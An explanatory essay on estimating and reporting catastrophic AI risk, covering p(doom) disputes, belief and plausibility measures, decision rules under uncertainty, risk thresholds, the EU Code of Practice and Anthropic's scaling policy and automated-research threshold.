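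These results are encouraging, but they concern facts about the present with fairly narrow ranges. The unemployment range extended about 5% either side of the estimate, whereas the top of Righetti's starting range for the annual risk of an epidemic is 70 times the bottom. Readers may also overlook how wide a range is. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range's width did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. A risk report should therefore include both the range and an explanation that it is wide.

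### Whether to give a number at all

Many public figures have given a "p(doom)", their guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists figures from about 10% to 99.99%. Some people use the term to mean the probability of extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who recently gave 10–20%, said that anyone who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

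Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. A car insurer can justify a probability by pointing to thousands of similar drivers, but human extinction through AI has no similar cases. People have suggested the extinction of other species or the industrial revolution as comparisons, but we cannot infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

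A forecaster could also derive a probability from a theory, but no theory links progress in AI to extinction in the way that forecasters can link asteroid impacts to global catastrophe. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics helps estimate how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. In the 2022 extinction tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A forecaster's record on other questions helps little in choosing between these estimates, because overestimating rare events barely affects the score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. It would take around a hundred million questions to show that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster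 under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score.

They suspect that most errors are overestimates, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a wrong forecast of zero, which leads cautious forecasters to give higher estimates. Away from zero, the asymmetry is modest. Forecasting 1% when the true risk is 0.1% adds about 0.007 to the expected penalty, roughly half what the opposite mistake adds, so either mistake could go unnoticed in a forecaster's record.

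Part of their objection is political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% estimate could seem to justify halting AI development, so a major decision could rest on a number with no method behind it. They still think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, and Narayanan advises the LEAP survey.

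Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which raises the question of how much.

Hickman also argues that numbers help show where people disagree. In her example, one person puts the extinction risk at one in a million and another at 10%. After an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day, the first person raises the estimate to one in 1,000, while the second moves only to 10.2%. The first person's estimate changes more because that person had given such an attack a 1% chance, while the second had given it 80%. They could learn something by arguing about cyberattacks, which are much easier to study than extinction.

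The figures in the example are inconsistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and extinction a one-in-1,000 chance if it happens, must put the overall risk of extinction at one in 100,000 or more (0.01 × 0.001), which is at least ten times the stated figure. The error supports Hickman's argument, since nobody could have found it if the first person had only said "negligible".

Explicit forecasts can also change visibly with the news. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before it happened. But they had troop movements and diplomatic news to work from, and the question resolved within months, so their success is little evidence that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction.

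The objection is weaker for billion-dollar worms, which have two precedents, than for a loss of control, which has none. In both cases, critics have nothing to examine if a forecast is only a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish their process and evidence. Without these, readers could not see the disagreements that Hickman hopes to find.

### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests reporting two more numbers alongside the probability. For example, someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, might be asked how likely the next roll is to show a star.

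You have seen three of the six faces, one with a star and two blank, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability for a star. But the evidence guarantees only the one star you have seen, which gives a probability of 1/6. Lohn calls this the Belief. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance about those three faces.

For a catastrophe, let C be the strength of the evidence that it will happen, N the strength of the evidence that it will not, and I the remaining ignorance. Then:

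C + N + I = 1

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. Two experts can give the same probability for very different reasons:

| C, N, I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Two experts can both give a probability of 25% for different reasons. The first claims to understand the process fully and attributes the remaining uncertainty to chance. The second knows almost nothing about the process, and the little evidence available happens to split one to three. A government that heard only "25%" from both would not know that research could greatly change the second estimate but not the first.

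The method can also show what two groups disagree about. Lohn applies it to the sceptical and concerned groups from the adversarial collaboration, using 0.1% and 25% as their estimates. If both groups had a Belief of 0.05%, they would agree on the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the evidence against it is. Nobody asked the groups for their Beliefs, so we don't know whether this was the case. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event.

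The conversion to a probability assumes that the ignorance, I, can be left out and the probability calculated from the known evidence alone. If the second expert instead split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the probability would be about 50%. Lohn's formula would also give a probability of 100% for an expert with a trace of evidence for a catastrophe and none against it.

Experts' estimates are harder to combine when they conflict. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% count as evidence against a catastrophe, the experts' agreement that one will happen has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their agreement that none will happen has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, while Yager's rule treats the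 conflict as ignorance.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% represent | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, lower than either. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, the rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem starting from even odds, so each estimate below 50% counts as independent evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts had instead started from a base rate of 0.1%, and each had learned something separate that raised the estimate, the same two estimates would combine to about 98%. If they had read the same evidence differently, another method that Lohn describes, logarithmic pooling, would give about 17%.

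Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes paradoxical results are an important shortcoming. He also notes that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities, so their figures for Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate. A Plausibility of 99.7% can also be mistaken for a forecast, although it means only that hardly any evidence rules the event out. Lohn expects "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" to motivate more aggressive policy, but it would be a mistake to act on them as if they were probabilities. Even for someone who never calculates either quantity, it is useful to ask how much evidence supports an event and how much rules it out.

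### Rewriting "the risk is low"

Suppose a developer writes in a draft report, "The risk that our model contributes to a biological catastrophe is low." The table turns this into a statement that others can check and dispute. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Event | A human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people |
| Period | Begins in 2027 |
| Central estimate | Releasing the model raises the probability by about 0.1 percentage points, from 0.3% to 0.4% (mean) |
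| Range | 90% range for the increase: 0.004 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Quality of evidence | Moderate on laboratory skill, from two trials of an earlier model; weak on how many people would try, with almost no direct data |
| Main assumption | Safeguards remove 90% of the added risk throughout the year; without them, the increase would be about 1 percentage point |
| Dissent | Two of eight outside reviewers put the increase at about 2 percentage points, because they expect many more attempts |
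| What would change it | Upwards: over 20% of novices complete the core tasks in a new trial, or the safeguards fail for a week. Downwards: the new trial finds little benefit from the model |

The central estimate gives both the increase in risk and the total, because a company deciding on a release needs the increase and a health ministry needs the total. It also specifies that the figures are means. If the distribution is roughly log-normal, the median increase would be only 0.04 points, so a developer that switched from the mean to the median between reports could appear to have more than halved the risk.

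The quality of the evidence has its own row because it differs between parts of the estimate. An overall rating of "moderate" would hide that the part with the weakest evidence, the number of people who would try, may matter most.

Intelligence standards support several of the other rows. ODNI tells analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong and identify signs that would change the judgement. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* likewise expect analysts to understand how a false assumption would affect an assessment. ODNI also requires analysts to compare major judgements with earlier ones. A developer that followed this rule would have to explain what new evidence or reasoning had led it to change its rating from "very low" to "low".

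Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to become too confident in a shared view, so the statement should include the dissenting figure even though it lies outside the developer's range. They also recommend giving both the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't, because people react differently to a chance of dying than to the equivalent chance of surviving. The developer could add that, even with the release, there is a 99.6% chance of no such epidemic in 2027.

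It is easy to add false precision when reporting an estimate, and one significant figure is usually enough. A simulation might return an increase of 0.107 percentage points, but the top of the range is 100 times the bottom, so the last two digits are meaningless. Rounding to the nearest whole percentage point would be worse than keeping them, because the total risk of 0.4% would be reported as zero. An experienced intelligence editor complains in The Cipher Brief that even the probability bands in ICD 203 require analysts to make distinctions that are too fine. For rare catastrophes, the important distinctions are between 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and a range can show which of these values are consistent with the evidence.

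A public statement may also have to leave out evidence that would help attackers. ODNI expects intelligence analysts to describe how good their sources are even when those sources are secret. A developer can similarly state which claim the withheld evidence supports and who outside the company has seen it. It can often disclose the effect on the estimate too, for example: "The published tests alone would support an increase of 0.05 percentage points. Tests that we cannot publish raised this to 0.1."

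The results most dangerous to publish are often those that show what a model can do. A public report that omits them therefore tends to look more reassuring than the full evidence, as METR's reviewers found when they read the internal version of Anthropic's August report.

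## Deciding when the estimate is uncertain

A risk estimate can help someone decide whether to release a model even if the top of its range is 100 times the bottom. They usually need to know only whether the risk is above or below the level at which one option becomes better than another.

Suppose that AI adds 0.1, 1.2 or 5 percentage points a year to the probability of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. (The middle figure matches the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the epidemic survey.) If each life is valued at $10 million, the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, so each added percentage point raises the expected loss by $10 billion a year. The table shows what a company or regulator would gain from a safeguard that halves the added risk.

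| Added risk per year | Expected loss | Loss avoided | Net gain if the safeguard costs $0.5 billion | Net gain if it costs $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | 0 | −$2.5 billion |
| 1.2 points | $12 billion | $6 billion | $5.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 5 points | $50 billion | $25 billion | $24.5 billion | $22 billion |

The safeguard costs $0.5 billion a year, so if it halves the risk, it at least breaks even whichever estimate is right. A regulator could therefore require it without resolving which estimate that is. Checking whether the safeguard does halve the risk would be more useful than refining the estimates. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would save $0.1 billion a year at the lowest estimate, a fifth of its cost.

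### What better information is worth

At $3 billion a year, the safeguard pays for itself only if AI adds more than 0.6 points. The estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, so the choice depends on how likely each one is. If the decision-maker gives the three estimates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the safeguard avoids an average loss of $4.6 billion (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 25), for a net gain of $1.6 billion. That makes it worth buying, even though it will probably cost more than it saves.

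Someone who could learn the true risk before deciding would skip the safeguard in the 60% of cases where the risk is low. That would save $2.5 billion each time, so perfect information is worth 0.6 × $2.5 billion, or $1.5 billion a year. For the $0.5 billion safeguard, perfect information is worth nothing, because skipping that safeguard would not be the better choice even if the risk were low.

Real tests make mistakes. One might give a reassuring result for 80% of low-risk models and 10% of the others. After a reassuring result, the safeguard would avoid an average loss of only $1.3 billion, so the company could drop it. Allowing for the mistakes, the test is worth about $0.9 billion a year. But if the test gave a reassuring result for half of the others, the safeguard would still avoid an average loss of $3.5 billion after such a result. The company would then keep the safeguard whatever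 the result, so the test would have no value for this decision.

This is a reason to favor research that could change the decision. In Parry and colleagues' panel, a hypothetical trial in which AI made novices five times as successful raised the median forecast by only 0.4 points. A large effect in a laboratory study might therefore not change the decision, but better evidence on how many people would attempt an attack could.

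### Choosing without agreed probabilities

A third option is to withhold the model, which removes the added risk but costs society $13 billion a year in lost benefits. The table gives the total annual cost of each option, including expected deaths, if the safeguard costs $3 billion.

| | 0.1 points | 1.2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | $1 billion | $12 billion | $50 billion |
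| Release with the safeguard | $3.5 billion | $9 billion | $28 billion |
| Withhold | $13 billion | $13 billion | $13 billion |

The simplest rule is to minimise expected loss. With the same 60%, 30% and 10%, the three options cost an average of $9.2 billion, $7.6 billion and $13 billion, so the company should release the model with the safeguard. But the answer can depend on a probability that nobody knows well. If the highest estimate had a 3% chance instead of 10%, and the lowest had 67% instead of 60%, the safeguard would no longer be worth its cost. An average also doesn't account for the possibility that a society may not recover from a disaster.

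Minimax regret is a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. The regret of an option is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best option in hindsight, and the rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. The largest regrets here are $37 billion for releasing the model without the safeguard, $15 billion for releasing it with the safeguard and $12 billion for withholding it, so under this rule the company should withhold it. But the result depends on the most extreme estimate, whether that estimate has a 10% chance of being right or one in a million. If the top of the range were 4 points instead of 5, the rule would favour releasing the model with the safeguard.

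The strictest form of precaution is to choose the option with the least bad worst case, which is again to withhold. This protects against ruin, but it also relies on the extreme estimate, and it gives no clear answer if withholding could also be disastrous, for example by delaying a vaccine until it is too late. The European Commission's Code of Practice endorses a milder form of precaution for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Its signatories recognise that they should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they look for risks.

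In robust decision-making, analysts test each option under many combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then try to improve it. In this example, a protected release is the cheapest option if AI adds between 0.6 and 2 points. People who disagree about the exact risk may still agree that it lies in that range. If they fear it is higher, the company could release the model to vetted users first and widen access only if monitoring finds no problem. Someone still has to choose which assumptions to test and what counts as failure. A staged plan also stops helping once anyone can download the model, because the company cannot take it back.

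### Fixed limits on risk

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power often set a maximum risk in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI developers could do the same. Aviation has a single limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators use two thresholds for a member of the public's risk of death per plant per year. They consider the risk unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

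Industries with two limits typically require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics find this phrase vague. If AI added 0.1 points, the $3 billion safeguard would cost six times what it saved, and a regulator would have to decide whether that ratio was grossly disproportionate.

For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. The epidemic in the example is 100 times as deadly, and even the lowest estimate of the added risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. A safeguard would have to remove 99.9% of that added risk to bring it down to 1 in a million. Halving the risk may be excellent value and still leave it far above what other industries accept.

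A limit also has to specify what it covers. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total almost unchanged. With AI, separate limits could let the total grow unnoticed. If ten developers were each allowed 0.1 points a year for each of biology, cyber and loss of control, the total could reach about 3 points a year.

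Whoever sets the limit must also state whether it applies to the median or the mean. In the example, the median is 0.1 points, which is below a limit of 0.5, and the mean is 0.92, which is above it.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable, but also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that none controls the total. Because AI risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think limits should inform decisions but not dictate them. Exceeding a limit might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

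### Capability thresholds as stand-ins

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as the most common approach in their safety frameworks. It is easier to measure what a model can do than how much harm will follow. Koessler and colleagues treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, and recommend that companies derive capability thresholds in three steps:

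1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model that links capabilities to harm.
3. Find the capability at which the modelled risk would exceed the limit unless the company added safeguards.

In Righetti's epidemic model, for example, AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the annual risk if another 10% of graduates can make influenza. If the added risk were proportional to the added share of graduates, a limit of 0.5 added points would put the capability threshold at about 6%. But if ten times as many people would attempt an attack as Righetti assumes, the threshold would have to be 0.6%, an effect far too small for the 153-person laboratory trial to detect. A company that publishes only the capability threshold doesn't show readers how many attackers it assumed.

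According to Koessler and colleagues, companies have tended to ask whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe rather than how likely it is to do so. This can make thresholds too strict, because a dangerous capability adds little risk if attackers cannot get the model or defences have improved. Rule-out testing adds further caution.

### What the EU Code requires

The Code of Practice combines these approaches. For each of the four named risks, such as cyber offence, signatories define measurable tiers based on capabilities and may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. Signatories must also explain why staying within the tiers, with the planned safeguards, keeps the risk acceptable. The Code sets no numerical limit, so two developers could comply while accepting quite different risks.

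Signatories to the Code must leave a safety margin because the model may improve after the assessment, testers may have failed to draw out its full ability, similar assessments may have been wrong before, and attackers may get around the safeguards. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it completes 40% of a set of tasks, and better tools have typically raised scores by 15 points within a year of release. The developer should act when the model reaches 25%. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so the developer has to justify choosing 15 points.

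If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Its report to the AI Office must give the reasons for proceeding and describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate them.

### One developer's share of the risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what would exist anyway. Koessler and colleagues think that limits should usually apply to this increase when AI worsens an existing danger, and that developers should express it in absolute terms. For example, a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

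The result depends heavily on whether "anyway" includes other companies' models. For example, five developers might have equally capable models, any one of which would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.3%. An attacker needs only one model, so each developer can correctly report that its own adds no risk given the other four, although the five together add one percentage point. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected models could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

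Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

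In the example of the five developers, that argument is right about the effect of one company's pause. But all five can make the same argument, and it does not make the total risk acceptable. Only an agreement among the five, or a regulator with authority over all of them, could remove the added percentage point.

The policy contains some checks on the argument. Anthropic must still report the absolute risk from its models. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether to go ahead, but if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has passed its threshold for automated AI research, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

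### Acting on expected progress

The threshold for automated research matters because AI that speeds up AI development could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly a substantial cause.

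Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet METR, after studying the company's internal data for 11 weeks, estimated that the rate of progress had only about doubled. Anthropic had clarified in April that its threshold refers to progress in capabilities, because the earlier wording could be read to mean productivity.

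Anthropic's August report put its models below the threshold of a twofold speed-up in progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's estimate for October was a twofold speed-up, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. A narrower estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Both ranges include values above and below 2, so the measurements alone make it about as likely as not that progress had doubled.

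People who knew the evidence drew different conclusions. In its review, METR concluded only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning level. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold itself. In an early version of its stock market listing filing, Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold but had not identified any current model as past it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather than on observations of current models.

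That announcement was a forecast about the pace of research, and Anthropic did not claim that a current model could cause a catastrophe. A forecast is a reasonable basis for starting safeguards that take months to build. If C is the cost of preparing early, L the loss that early preparation would prevent, and p the probability that the acceleration is real, preparing is worthwhile when:

p × L > C

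If the probability of harm is about one half, a company should prepare unless preparing costs more than half the loss it would prevent. Waiting until the probability is close to 1 makes sense only if preparing costs nearly as much as that loss.

The drawback is that the company forecasts its own progress. Anthropic acknowledged in the earlier filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately. METR also concluded that the public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* proposes making thresholds specific enough for evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Outsiders cannot run that check here, because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued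 that the redacted details could help others to accelerate too, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop, but the policy commits it to ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. These measures take time. If the pace of progress had doubled, the roughly three months between the August report and the November announcement would have seen as much progress as about six months at the earlier pace.
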